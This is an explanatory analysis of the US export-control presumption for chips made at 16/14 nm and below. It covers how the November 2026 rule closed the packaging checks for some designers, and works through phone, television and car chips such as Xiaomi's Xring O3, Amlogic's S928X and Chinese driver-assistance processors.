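Some reports in November 2026 gave the impression that the United States had just extended its controls to 16 and 14 nm chips. The headline of Morales's article, for example, linked the reported pause at TSMC to export rules that "flag decade-old 16nm and 14nm nodes". According to the article's summary, foundries could also no longer rely on a customer's specifications because of the November rule.

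The presumption for chips at 16/14 nm and below took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. The same note banned companies from relying on an unapproved customer's description. BIS had used 16/14 nm and non-planar transistors since October 2022 to identify the Chinese logic-chip factories that needed special restrictions.

The presumption and the limit of 30 billion transistors were already in place, and the November rule removes ways around them for some designers. Morrison Foerster describes the November change as narrowing the options under the earlier rule, which it calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

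The presumption had caused little trouble for most makers of ordinary chips. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to add only 375 licence applications a year, across all countries and kinds of chips. A Chinese company with a 16 nm television chip could avoid needing a licence by having a qualifying company package it. The November rule stopped Chinese designers from using the two packaging checks, so the presumption now caught the same chip even though the threshold had not changed.

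## Which designers can still rebut the presumption

Chinese designers were not the only ones to lose the packaging checks. According to 이, foundries and packaging companies can no longer use either check if the designer, or the headquarters of its ultimate parent, is in:

- any country in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia; or
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

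Only approved and authorised designers can still use the datasheet route. Morrison Foerster reports more generally that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are located.

All other designers can still use the checks. For example, a small South Korean designer with no ties to the countries above can have an approved company package its chip and certify the transistor count, even if the designer has never dealt with BIS.

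The three country groups overlap. D:1 covers national-security concerns, and D:4 covers missile technology. Israel, where many companies design chips, is in D:4. But in January 2025 BIS exempted countries also in group A:5 or A:6 from a similar licence requirement, and Israel is in A:6. If BIS has kept that exemption, Israeli designers can probably still rebut the presumption.

BIS also let the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Designers in a newly added country would presumably lose the checks too.

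The packaging checks did not consider a chip's purpose, but a chip that passed them could then use the ordinary exclusion for chips not meant for data centres. Without that route, a Shanghai phone-chip designer can no longer reach the exclusion. Some news reports described the change differently. Faisal wrote that BIS had scrapped an exemption for chips designed for non-AI uses, and 박 relays a similar account from the FT.

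### The approved list

Of the 33 companies that BIS first put on the approved list, 26 are American, counting the US arm of BAE Systems. The others are MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi from Japan, and Infineon, Nokia and NXP from Europe. Several sell the kinds of chips that Chinese designers now struggle to get made. MediaTek designs phone and television processors, Realtek designs television chips, and NXP and Infineon supply carmakers. A place on the list means that BIS trusts a company's figures, not that its chips are harmless. Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, which design AI accelerators, are also on it.

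The Straits Times reported on 20 November that the list had no mainland Chinese companies. Samsung was not on the original list of designers either, although it designs phone processors and is an approved packaging company. It can presumably use authorised status instead.

A company applies by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. A committee of several US agencies then reviews the company's export-control record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion, as well as its home country's export controls. The applicant must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement or stop the company from getting licences. BIS can later suspend or revoke a listing.

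It is not entirely clear whether a company that designs only ordinary chips can apply. In one passage, BIS describes applicants as designers that plan to produce a 3A090.a chip, which television-chip companies normally don't plan to do. The eligibility conditions are looser, requiring only that the company has designed, packaged or tested chips, or has credible plans to. BIS probably intended the looser conditions to apply, since Realtek got onto the list.

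### Authorised status after December 2026

Until 31 December 2026, an eligible designer can be authorised simply by giving the foundry the required information. The eligible places are Taiwan and the countries in groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe.

After that date, only applicants for the approved list can be authorised, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been unclear about when their 180 days begin. Under the text of the January 2025 rule, they start when the company applies. But when BIS postponed the deadline in April 2026, it wrote that applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after 31 December. A company that applied on 1 September 2026 would keep its status until 28 February 2027 on the first reading, and until 29 June on the second. On the first reading, a company that applied in June 2026 would have no status left by January,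 so it would be worse off for applying early.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the postponement to lead to 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. Many small companies may therefore have neither status by mid-2027. For a Taiwanese start-up this is only a nuisance, because it can go back to the packaging checks. A start-up in Singapore can't use those checks, and it never qualified for authorised status.

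### The order of the decision

A foundry with a new order can work through the rule in this order:

1. Is it a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or smaller process, or with non-planar transistors? If not, the presumption does not apply.
2. Where is the designer? If it is in one of the affected countries, the packaging checks are closed.
3. Where is the headquarters of its ultimate parent? An affected country closes the packaging checks here too, even if the designer is somewhere else. A parent in a D:5 country or Macau also rules out approved and authorised status.
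4. Is the designer approved or authorised? If so, a datasheet showing that the chip is not a 3A090.a item rebuts the presumption.
5. If the designer has neither status, are the packaging checks still open to it, and does the chip pass one?
6. If the presumption still stands, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a item. It needs a licence if the destination, or the nationality of a company in the deal, calls for one.

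Suppose four companies each ask TSMC to make and package the same 3 nm phone processor. It has a TPP of 400, a performance density of 3.6 and 22 billion transistors, so it is far from the thresholds for an AI chip. Before 19 November, TSMC could have cleared it for any of them by certifying the transistor count.

The company in Shanghai now needs a licence. It is in a D:5 country, so it cannot use the packaging checks or get either status. Delivering the chips to a phone factory in Mexico would not help, because the licence requirement applies to companies from D:5 countries anywhere in the world.

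A Singapore company with a Chinese parent gets the same result. Its location and its parent each prevent it from using the packaging checks. Moving to Tokyo would put it in an A:5 country, but its Chinese parent would still keep it from being authorised.

The Malaysian company has Malaysian founders and no Chinese owners. It loses the packaging checks only because it is in Malaysia, and it cannot be authorised because Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5. It can apply for the approved list because it has no tie to a D:5 country or Macau. In the meantime, TSMC needs a licence to send the chips to Malaysia. It may not need one to send them to the factory in Mexico, because BIS has repealed the worldwide licence requirement and the company is not from a D:5 country.

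The fourth company is Taiwanese and on the approved list. After it sends TSMC a datasheet with the chip's TPP and performance density, TSMC can ship the processor as an ordinary chip. The customer can even be a Chinese phone brand, as long as no other restriction applies to it.

### Hidden owners and intermediaries

All of this depends on the foundry knowing who the designer is and who owns it. The Sophgo case shows that a foundry can get this badly wrong. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of AI-chip dies from TSMC. Sophgo denies doing business with Huawei.

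Sophgo was openly Chinese, so the foundry would now stop its order at the second step. A front company in Japan with a concealed Chinese parent would be harder to catch. It could appear to qualify as an authorised designer, and TSMC could then accept its datasheet. The form that authorised designers complete is meant to expose such companies. It covers ownership and warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any "yes" that remains unexplained before it goes ahead.

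According to Tom's Hardware, Moolenaar also argued in his August 2026 letter that BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks required by the January 2025 rule. This is probably because the presumption relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Without that requirement, a foundry could presume that a die was an AI chip and still need no licence to ship it to a company in Singapore with no known Chinese parent. The new licence requirement for Singapore and the other four countries closes that gap there.

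Some intermediaries turn other firms' chip plans into finished layouts and place the foundry orders for them. If a Taiwanese company does this for a customer in Shanghai, it matters a great deal which of them counts as the "designer". BIS added five definitions in January 2025, including ones for foundries and packaging companies, but none for designers. A foundry that looked only at the name on the order could treat a Chinese chip as a Taiwanese one, which is probably why TSMC also checks intermediaries.

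The presumption depends on a company's ultimate parent, and a Chinese investor with a 20% stake is not usually the parent. But in the data-centre part of the November rule, BIS requires foundries to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A foundry that runs one set of checks for both purposes will find many stakes that do not determine whether the presumption applies.

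### Why foundries may stop too much

A foundry that is unsure about an order has good reasons to stop it. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the die found in Huawei's accelerator. No single order from a small designer is worth that risk. If other customers are waiting for the same production line, a delay also costs the foundry much less than it costs the designer.

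This caution could partly explain the holds on non-Chinese developers' chips that Nikkei reported, according to Faisal. The holds don't prove it, since TSMC would have had to stop some orders from Malaysian or Singaporean designers anyway. But a hold does not necessarily mean that the rule requires one, and a designer may be able to restart its order just by documenting its ownership or its authorised status.

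### The argument over closing the checks

The government's best argument is that the transistor count let AI chips through. Even an honest packaging company would not catch a shell company that split an AI chip into small packages, because each piece would pass the transistor count.

A designer might not even need to split its chip. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 made on TSMC's 7 nm process, has a die of 826 square millimetres, a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of about 6.0. A version scaled down to 330 square millimetres at the same performance density would have a TPP of about 2,000, enough to fall under 3A090.a if it is meant for data centres. By the quick method it would have just under 30 billion transistors, so it would have passed the packaging check. The foundry would then have had to classify it by its computing power, relying on little more than the customer's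 word.

It is harder to say how often this happened. The Sophgo case came to light before the packaging checks existed, so it is not evidence that they failed. The closest thing to public evidence is a Straits Times report that some Chinese AI-chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify how.

The main objection is that BIS now sorts chips by owner instead of by capability. The four companies above ordered identical processors and got three different results. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from BIS itself, which wrote in January 2025 that if an approved packaging company could confirm that a chip was within the limit, it was "very unlikely such item is an advanced AI IC". It made no exception for Chinese designers. BIS argued that Chinese companies might face pressure to lie. That was a reason to reject their datasheets,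 but the packaging checks did not rely on them.

The objection is strongest for older processes. Nvidia's V100, the A100's predecessor, used a 12 nm process derived from TSMC's 16 nm one. Its die was very large, at 815 square millimetres, but its TPP was only about 2,000 and its performance density about 2.5, which would put it outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b today. If one of the best data-centre chips of its generation falls below the thresholds, a 16 nm television chip poses little threat.

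A defender of the rule can reply that capability still matters, but that BIS now judges it when someone applies for a licence. BIS can ask for design details that a foundry may not be allowed to examine, and it can compare orders from companies that look unrelated. A foundry sees only its own customers, so it could easily miss an AI chip split between two foundries. This argument is convincing for large chips on advanced processes, but much less so as a reason for BIS to review every 16 nm chip. The designer also has to wait for a licence even when BIS is certain to grant it.

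BIS could have written a narrower rule, for example by keeping the packaging checks for 16 nm to 12 nm chips, or by lowering the transistor limit for Chinese designers to a level that allows phone processors but not AI accelerators. Either option would have left companies some room to evade the rule by splitting a chip into pieces, especially the lower limit, since a determined company could use more and smaller pieces. But makers of ordinary chips could still have rebutted the presumption without US government approval.

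### What BIS has said about consumer chips

BIS did not say in the November rule's summary or press release whether it meant to cover phone, television and car chips, but it knew that the presumption caught ordinary chips. In January 2025, it explained that it had provided the three routes to exclude "the substantial number of low-risk transactions potentially captured" by the new requirement. Less than two years later, it closed two of those routes to Chinese designers, who had never been able to use the third. BIS is very unlikely to have overlooked the effect on low-risk chips. It probably accepted that effect so that it could see every advanced order from a Chinese designer, and expected to license the harmless ones, although it did not promise this in either document.

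## The test applied to Xiaomi and Oppo smartphone chips

Chinese phone brands buy most of their main processors from other companies, chiefly Qualcomm in San Diego and MediaTek in Taiwan, and a few brands also design their own. TSMC can make both kinds on the same production line. But the presumption depends on who designed the chip, not whose phone it goes into, so it can apply to the chip in one of a brand's phones and not to the chip in another.

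### Processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek

When Xiaomi buys a Snapdragon processor, Qualcomm is the designer, so TSMC can clear the chip based on Qualcomm's datasheet, regardless of Xiaomi's nationality.

Qualcomm has been on the approved list since January 2025, and there is no sign that BIS has removed it. Even if BIS removed it, Qualcomm could still try the packaging checks, which remain open to American designers.

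Xiaomi can do none of this for its own chips, because the test depends on where a company has its headquarters. Xiaomi's are in Beijing, although it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

### The Xring O3 in numbers

Xiaomi announced the Xring O3, its second high-end phone processor, on 24 August 2026. Its Weibo post did not name the foundry (Simons, *Google, take note*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was TSMC, using a 3 nm process (AsiaOne, *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say*, 2026). Samsung would have faced the same legal test if it had made the chip.

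*Xiaomi launches three self-developed chips* (许, 2026) reports that the Xring O3 has 24 billion transistors, 26% more than its predecessor, the Xring O1. That implies about 19 billion for the O1, which matches what Xiaomi said when it launched that chip in May 2025. The best source for the O3's size and AI performance is a short item on a small Hungarian hardware site, Hardware Compass' *Bemutatta a Xiaomi az XRing O3 csúcsprocesszort* (2026). It gives an area of 133 square millimetres and an AI block that does 200 trillion operations per second (200 TOPS). Its transistor count matches 许's, which makes the other two numbers somewhat more credible.

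A count of 24 billion transistors is well below the limit of 30 billion, but the quick method of counting might have given a figure much closer to it. That method multiplies the die's area by the maximum transistor density of the process, so a die of 133 square millimetres stays under the limit only if the maximum is below about 226 million transistors per square millimetre. The O3 averages about 180 million, but outside estimates of the maximum for TSMC's newer 3 nm processes come close to 226 million. TSMC could have settled any doubt by counting from the layout file.

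Computing power is less clear-cut, because Hardware Compass does not say what size of number the 200 TOPS refers to. These are the likeliest readings:

| If "200 TOPS" means | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations | 1,600 | 12.0 |
| 8-bit operations, with the speed doubled by skipping zeros | 800 | 6.0 |
| Dense 4-bit operations | 800 | 6.0 |

On the first reading, the O3 has a TPP of 1,600, exactly the lower 3A090.a threshold, and about twice the performance density needed. The graphics unit also counts, and would raise the TPP a little above the threshold. Simons reports that this unit has eight neural accelerators of its own but doesn't say how fast they are.

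The other two readings seem more likely. Xiaomi advertised 44 TOPS for the O1, and a more than fourfold increase in fifteen months would be remarkable if both figures measured the same thing. At 8 bits, the O1's figure gives a TPP of 352. Its die was 109 square millimetres, so its performance density was about 3.2, and the chip was far below both thresholds.

The answer doesn't decide how the O3 would be classified on its merits. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres stays outside 3A090.a as long as its TPP is below 4,800. Even if the 200 TOPS were for 16-bit numbers, the AI block's TPP would be only 3,200. So the O3 is very probably an ordinary chip, but on the first reading that is only because it is for phones and tablets. A foundry can't take that purpose into account until it has rebutted the presumption.

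### The O3 before and after 19 November

The table follows the O3 through the test under the old and new rules, with a Qualcomm phone processor for comparison.

| Question | O3 before 19 November | O3 now | Qualcomm processor now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an advanced logic chip? | Yes (3 nm) | Yes (3 nm) | Yes, at 16/14 nm or below |
| Where is the designer's headquarters? | Beijing | Beijing | San Diego |
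| Is the designer approved or authorised? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it use the packaging checks? | Yes, and 24 billion transistors would pass | No | Yes, but it doesn't need them |
| Does the presumption stand? | No, once TSMC or an approved company certifies the count | Yes | No, once Qualcomm supplies a datasheet |
| Does it need an AI-chip licence? | No | Yes | No |

The "before" column assumes that TSMC or a company on BIS's list packages the O3. The packager's identity is not public, but Xiaomi says the chip was already in mass production in August, so there was presumably a lawful way to produce it then.

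The O3 is the same chip in both columns. The Straits Times reports that TSMC used to check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to see whether US controls applied, but can no longer do so for affected customers. According to *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), an article on the Japanese phone site すまほん!!, a lawyer briefed on the matter told the Financial Times that TSMC and Samsung now also need licences for consumer chips made on advanced processes.

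A US ruling on the O3 could change the result, but Xiaomi probably doesn't have one, because it had little reason to request a ruling while the packaging check was available.

### What Oppo has at stake

Finding an Oppo chip to apply the test to is much harder. The FT listed Oppo with Xiaomi and Vivo among the companies whose phone chips TSMC makes. すまほん!! names the O3 as the Xiaomi chip at risk but doesn't identify an Oppo chip.

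Oppo once designed its own chips through a subsidiary, Zeku. Zeku's MariSilicon X was an imaging chip, made by TSMC on a 6 nm process, that worked alongside a main processor bought from another company. Oppo closed Zeku in May 2023, blaming the weak phone market. Zeku was reportedly working on a main processor at the time, but none ever reached a phone.

The FT's sentence could therefore refer to the chips TSMC makes that go into Oppo's phones. Qualcomm and MediaTek design the important ones, and the rules don't block those. The sentence could also refer to a smaller chip of Oppo's own, or to a project Oppo hasn't announced. If TSMC makes such a chip at 16 nm or below, the presumption applies to it just as it does to the O3, even if it is only a modest imaging chip.

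The first meaning seems more likely for Oppo. The second is plausible for Vivo, because it has kept designing its own imaging chips, including the 6 nm V3 from 2023. Delaying such a chip would be awkward, since the phone's camera software is written around it, but the phone would still have a processor.

Until someone names an affected Oppo chip, there is no good reason to list Oppo with Xiaomi as a company whose own processors are threatened by the rules. The rules probably affect Oppo more through a supplier.

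### Unisoc and cheap phones

That supplier is Unisoc, a Shanghai company that sells processors for inexpensive phones. Chinese phone brands buy its chips much as they buy Qualcomm's, but Unisoc is a Chinese designer. Buying a processor from another company is therefore safe only if that company can still rebut the presumption.

Unisoc's recent phone chips mostly use TSMC's 12 nm and 6 nm processes, both of which are below the 16/14 nm threshold. Xiaomi's Redmi A5, for example, has a 12 nm Unisoc processor, and Realme, a brand with close ties to Oppo, has used Unisoc chips in several of its cheapest models.

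These processors look even less like AI accelerators than the O3 does. Unisoc's T820, a 6 nm chip, has an AI block rated at 8 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 64 at 8 bits. It would need to be 75 times as fast to reach the main threshold. The foundry must still presume that the T820 and Unisoc's 12 nm processors are data-centre AI chips.

The accounts of the FT and Reuters reports don't mention Unisoc, so it is unclear whether TSMC has stopped any of the company's orders. Unisoc could have a US ruling on some of its older chips, or be waiting for one. The rules are fairly clear, though, that TSMC should not be shipping Unisoc's 12 nm and 6 nm processors without a ruling or a licence.

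### How many phones this affects

Xring chip volumes are very small. According to AsiaOne, one of Reuters' sources said Xiaomi planned to ship 200,000 to 300,000 units of the Xiaomi 18 Fold, its folding phone with the O3 chip. Hardware Compass gives the same range for the first production run but mentions both the phone and a tablet, the Pad 9 Pro Max.

Xiaomi sold 65 million handsets in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would sell 130 million in a year, and 300,000 folding phones would be about 0.2% of them. AsiaOne reports that Xiaomi had sold about 150,000 phones with the O1 chip by August 2026, which is roughly 0.1% of the phones it sold over that time. More than a million devices have used the O1, but most were not phones.

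Counting phones understates what is at stake for Xiaomi, because a folding phone is expensive. Xiaomi's average handset sold for 1,329 yuan. If the 18 Fold brought in 10,000 yuan apiece, which is an assumption, 300,000 of them would be worth 3 billion yuan, or between 1.5% and 2% of a year's handset revenue. Xiaomi is also designing chips so that it depends less on outside suppliers, but it now depends on a US licence that a Snapdragon phone doesn't need.

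Unisoc's chip volumes are much larger. Market trackers estimated that it supplied roughly 10% to 14% of the world's smartphone processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The research firm IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026, which would leave about 1.1 billion. If Unisoc still supplies even a tenth of that market, its chips go into around 110 million phones a year, over 300 times the most that Xiaomi planned for the 18 Fold.

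Some of those phones aren't exposed, because they use older 28 nm Unisoc chips, which the presumption doesn't cover, or come from brands outside China. Huawei's phones are also excluded, since its recent processors come from the Chinese foundry SMIC. As a rough guess, about one in ten phones from Chinese brands has a processor that now needs US approval. Nearly all of these are cheap phones with Unisoc chips, though news coverage has concentrated on Xiaomi's flagship.

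This is a guess about how many phones the rule could reach, not how many it has delayed. If BIS licenses Unisoc's chips quickly, most of those phones would no longer be at risk of delay.

### What a delay of some weeks would do

The rules may barely affect the 18 Fold. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 470 dies the size of the O3. If three quarters of them work, 300,000 phones need around 850 wafers, which is a very small order for TSMC. Production was under way by late August, and Xiaomi planned to launch the phone in September. TSMC could well have delivered most of the chips before 19 November, and chips already in transit that day had until 21 December to arrive. Xiaomi would run short if the phone sold better than expected, or if the tablet needed many more chips.

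A phone planned for 2027 is at greater risk, and the size of that risk depends on exactly what the foundry has stopped. If Xiaomi wanted to launch one in late May, TSMC would have to start the wafers in late November. Making the wafers takes roughly three months on an advanced process, packaging and testing take about another month, and the phone factory then needs perhaps two months to build up stock.

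If BIS takes ten weeks to approve a licence application made in early December, the licence arrives in mid-February. If TSMC makes the chips in the meantime and only holds back deliveries, they will still be unfinished when the licence arrives, and the launch goes ahead in May. If TSMC won't start the wafers without a licence, the whole schedule moves back by almost three months, and the phone launches in mid-August. Xiaomi launched its main flagship, the Xiaomi 17, in late September 2025. If it launched its main flagship in the same month in 2027, the delayed phone would be the company's newest for only about six weeks. The launch date therefore depends heavily on whether TSMC has only paused shipments, as the FT reported, or halted orders, as Reuters reported.

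Cheap phones are harder to delay than folding phones, which a brand can sell later at much the same price. The maker of a phone with a 12 nm Unisoc chip earns very little on each one and has to keep shops stocked, because a shop that runs out will sell the customer another brand's phone. Memory is already expensive, so a small brand may not have the money to stockpile processors as well.

A chip still in development can face repeated delays. The foundry has to send its first samples to the designer for testing, and since this is an export, it presumably needs a licence. If testing reveals a fault, the designer sends a corrected layout and waits for new samples. If the licence covers only the first version, the new samples could require a second application.

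Xiaomi's Xring O100 is at about this stage. It is a 6 nm AI processor meant to run the company's language model, MiMo, on consumer devices. Xiaomi said in August that it had finished developing the O100 and a 3 nm car chip, and planned to use both in 2027. TSMC has the contract to make the O100. The O100 will probably be harder to get through a US review than the O3, because its only purpose is to run AI models. 许 describes it as a "high-bandwidth AI accelerator". It may still fall well short of the thresholds, but BIS will have more reason to ask what else a customer could do with several thousand of them.

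## The test applied to television and car chips

Television brands and carmakers also buy many of their processors from specialist designers, so the presumption affects them much as it affects phone makers. A television processor has far too little computing power to be an AI accelerator, but the most powerful car processors come close to the legal threshold for one, and some may be above it.

### Two processors for 8K video

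A television's main processor decodes the video, adjusts the picture to suit the screen and runs the apps. MediaTek and Realtek in Taiwan design many of these processors, and Amlogic in Shanghai is one of the largest mainland Chinese designers. Samsung and LG design some for their own sets.

A television plugs into the wall and has plenty of room to shed heat, so it doesn't need a 3 nm chip. Many cheap sets still use 28 nm processors, which are outside the presumption. But high-resolution video has pushed newer designs onto finer processes. Amlogic moved much of its range to 12 nm years ago and has since added 6 nm chips. MediaTek chose TSMC's 7 nm process for the Pentonic 2000, an 8K television processor it announced in 2021.

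Amlogic's S928X is a 12 nm processor for 8K set-top boxes, which do much of the same work as a television processor. Its AI block does 3.2 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 26 at 8 bits. It would have to be nearly 190 times as fast to reach the main threshold of 4,800. Its transistor count is also far below the limit. A 12 nm process fits little more than 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even a die of 100 square millimetres would have only about 3 billion, a tenth of what the packaging checks allowed.

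| Question | Amlogic S928X | MediaTek Pentonic 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an advanced logic chip? | Yes (12 nm) | Yes (7 nm) |
| Where is the designer's headquarters? | Shanghai | Hsinchu, Taiwan |
| Can the foundry accept the designer's datasheet? | No | Yes, MediaTek is approved |
| Can it use the packaging checks? | Not since 19 November | Yes, but it doesn't need them |
| Does the presumption stand? | Yes, unless BIS has ruled on the chip | No, once MediaTek supplies a datasheet |

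TSMC can therefore ship the more advanced chip freely but must presume that the less advanced one is a data-centre AI chip. A Realtek processor would be treated like MediaTek's, because both companies are on the approved list.

The television's brand doesn't matter, so a Chinese brand can avoid the problem by using MediaTek chips, and an American company can run into it by using Amlogic chips. Google, for example, used an Amlogic chip in its Chromecast with Google TV, a small streaming device, then switched to MediaTek for the successor.

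### Are television chips actually delayed?

The accounts of the pause don't mention any television chip that TSMC has held back, so Amlogic's exposure is inferred from the rule. Amlogic may already have US rulings on some of its chips, in which case TSMC could keep making those.

Rockchip, another mainland designer, says it is in that position. It makes processors for television boxes, tablets and car dashboards, including the RK3588, an 8 nm chip with a 6 TOPS AI block. On 27 November it told investors that the new rule did not affect it and that it had always used licences and BIS classification rulings for its advanced chips made abroad, according to Yicai's *瑞芯微：公司不受此次BIS新规影响* (2026).

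ASR Microelectronics, a Shanghai designer of communications chips, gave a similar answer on 19 November. An investor had asked whether TSMC had told ASR that it would no longer make ASR's chips below 12 nm. ASR denied this, according to 钛媒体's *是否接到台积电不给公司供应12nm以下流片的通知？*, and said that both its own chips and those it develops for customers could still go into production if a BIS classification showed that they were unrestricted.

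Both companies had shareholders to reassure, and neither said how many of its chips have a ruling. Still, Rockchip's answer suggests that some makers of consumer chips prepared better than the car industry did. Someone in the car-chip business gave the estimate that only a handful of Chinese companies used to apply for US approval, and that person may not have known what television-chip companies were doing.

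### Television parts that the presumption doesn't reach

Most of the other chips in a television use much older processes. The display drivers, which set the voltage of each column of pixels, have to handle higher voltages than a processor and are commonly made at around 100 nm or above. Power chips and audio amplifiers are similar. Timing controllers, which control when the drivers update the picture, need more logic but can usually be made at 28 nm or older.

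Wi-Fi chips come closer to being covered by the presumption. Many use planar 22 or 28 nm processes, which are outside it, but some of the newest use finer processes. The presumption doesn't cover the television's memory chips.

A Chinese television brand whose Amlogic order is on hold can still get nearly every other part, but the factory can't finish a set without its processor.

### Which car chips are advanced enough

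A modern car contains hundreds of chips, most of them microcontrollers, which are small processors that each control a part such as a window, an airbag or a brake. They need little computing power, and carmakers prefer parts with a long record of reliability, so most microcontrollers use processes from 28 nm to well over 100 nm. There are exceptions, such as a family of 16 nm microcontrollers announced by NXP, a Dutch company on the approved list. If a Chinese designer moved to 16 nm, its microcontrollers would fall under the presumption.

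The cockpit processor runs the dashboard screens, navigation and voice control, and is closely related to a phone processor. 李 reports that one company makes its cockpit chips on a 4 nm process. The Dragon Eagle One, from SiEngine in Wuhan, uses a less advanced 7 nm process. SiEngine says the chip has 8.8 billion transistors and an 8 TOPS AI block, which gives it a TPP of 64. Before November it would easily have passed a packaging check, but it now needs a US ruling or a licence. Qualcomm's 7 nm cockpit chip, which many Chinese carmakers use, needs only a datasheet.

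Driver-assistance processors take in images from the car's cameras and run the neural networks that recognise other road users and plan the car's path. Carmakers want as much computing power as they can get for this AI work, but the presumption also catches some chips with very little. Horizon's Journey 2, a 28 nm chip, does 4 trillion operations per second, and a foundry can treat it as an ordinary chip. Its successor, the Journey 3, does 5 trillion and has a TPP of only 40, but a foundry must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip because it is made on a 16 nm process.

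### The driver-assistance chips in numbers

Several Chinese car chips have advertised figures near or above 600 TOPS. A figure of 600 is enough for a TPP of 4,800 if it counts dense 8-bit operations, but carmakers rarely say how they counted. A company can double its figure by skipping zeros and double it again by using 4-bit numbers.

The table gives the TPP of four chips on each reading. Anything from 4,800 up is a 3A090.a chip, whatever it is for.

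| Chip | Advertised or implied speed | TPP if dense 8-bit | TPP if dense 4-bit, or 8-bit with zeros skipped | TPP if 4-bit with zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Journey 6P | 560 TOPS | 4,480 | 2,240 | 1,120 |
| Xpeng Turing | About 750 TOPS | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Nio NX9031 | About 1,016 TOPS | 8,128 | 4,064 | 2,032 |
| Xinxin Hangtu X9 (planned) | 3,000 TOPS | 24,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |

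The Journey 6P is below the threshold of 4,800 on every reading, but on the strictest one the margin could be as little as 7%. Another 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second from its other processing units would take it to the threshold. 杨 reports that Horizon's founder, Yu Kai, wrote that his company's chips were nowhere near the specifications of the large data-centre chips that BIS wants to restrict, and that approval was just a formality. The first claim is fair if he was comparing them with Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, but less fair as a description of how far the 6P is from the legal threshold. Most of Horizon's other chips are far less powerful, and the Journey 6 family starts at about 10 TOPS.

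Xpeng's figure comes from its G7, a car it launched in 2025 with three Turing chips and a claimed total of about 2,250 TOPS. Each chip is 25% above the threshold if that total counts dense 8-bit operations, but well below it if the total assumes that the chips skip zeros.

It is harder to tell whether Nio's NX9031 exceeds the threshold. Nio has said that one NX9031 performs as well as four of the industry's flagship chips, which people usually take to mean Nvidia's Orin X. Nvidia advertises the Orin X at 254 TOPS, or 1,016 for four, but that figure includes the doubling from skipped zeros. If Nio's chip matches four Orin X chips on the same basis, it does about 508 trillion dense operations per second and has a TPP of about 4,060, which is below the threshold. If it does 1,000 trillion dense operations per second, its TPP is well above the threshold.

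Nvidia's newer Thor processor shows how much these figures can shrink. Nvidia advertises a version for robots at 2,070 trillion operations per second, counted at 4 bits with zeros skipped. Counted at 8 bits without skipping zeros, the speed is about 517 trillion, which gives a TPP of roughly 4,140. A chip with "2,000 TOPS" on its datasheet can therefore be outside 3A090.a if it is not for data centres.

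The X9 is different because none of the usual ways of counting operations brings it below the threshold. Xinxin Hangtu, a Chinese designer of driving chips, is aiming for 3,000 TOPS of "large-model" computing power in 2027, according to 网易's *新芯航途CEO李宗霖：2027年推出X9* (2026). If these were 8-bit operations with no zeros skipped, the X9 would be 50% faster than an H200. That is hard to believe for a car chip, so the company is probably counting 4-bit operations. Even if its figure also includes the speedup from skipping zeros, the X9 would have a TPP of 6,000. The 3,000 TOPS figure is a development target, and the finished chip may be slower.

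### How carmakers got these chips before November

The smaller chips could use the packaging checks. Someone in the chip industry told 李 that companies had sized their chips to stay just under the limit of 30 billion transistors and were now in trouble.

This didn't work for the NX9031, which has more than 50 billion transistors. Nio completed the design in July 2024, six months before BIS introduced the presumption. Once the presumption applied, the chip was too large for either check, so Nio needed a US classification ruling or a licence. Nio was able to get a ruling because it had worked on compliance since the start of the design, according to the Chinese car-technology outlet Chedongxi's *地平线蔚来接连发声，国产智驾芯片怎么了？* (2026).

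Neither the ruling nor William Li's remarks about the chip on Nio's earnings call show which reading of the NX9031's speed is right. BIS could have decided that the chip is outside 3A090.a, or that it falls under 3A090.a but isn't meant for data centres. In the second case, a licence exception might cover it, subject to advance notice to BIS for Chinese customers.

Horizon's Journey 6P may also have been too large for the checks, since it reportedly has 37 billion transistors and is made on a 7 nm process. If that figure is right, the 6P already needed a ruling or a licence before the November rule, which didn't change its legal position. Its pending application would then result from the January 2025 rule.

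According to 李, some companies instead filed their applications jointly with a foreign designer that the US government had approved. In principle, the foundry could then accept the approved company's datasheet, but it was always open to doubt whether that company had really designed the chip. Investors and people in the supply chain told 李 that even these joint projects may now have to wait for BIS.

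Others applied directly to BIS. 李 reports that a leading Chinese driving-chip company applied in July 2026 for two of its main chips, but waited until the rule took effect to apply for several more powerful ones.

According to 网易's *黑芝麻智能：华山A2000已取得美国BIS的CCATS分类裁定* (2026), Black Sesame says it made export compliance part of its development process even earlier, in early 2025, after BIS published the January rule, and treats it as a milestone like tape-out. Its 7 nm driving chip, the A2000, received its ruling at the end of that year. 李 adds that the review involved both the Commerce and Defense Departments.

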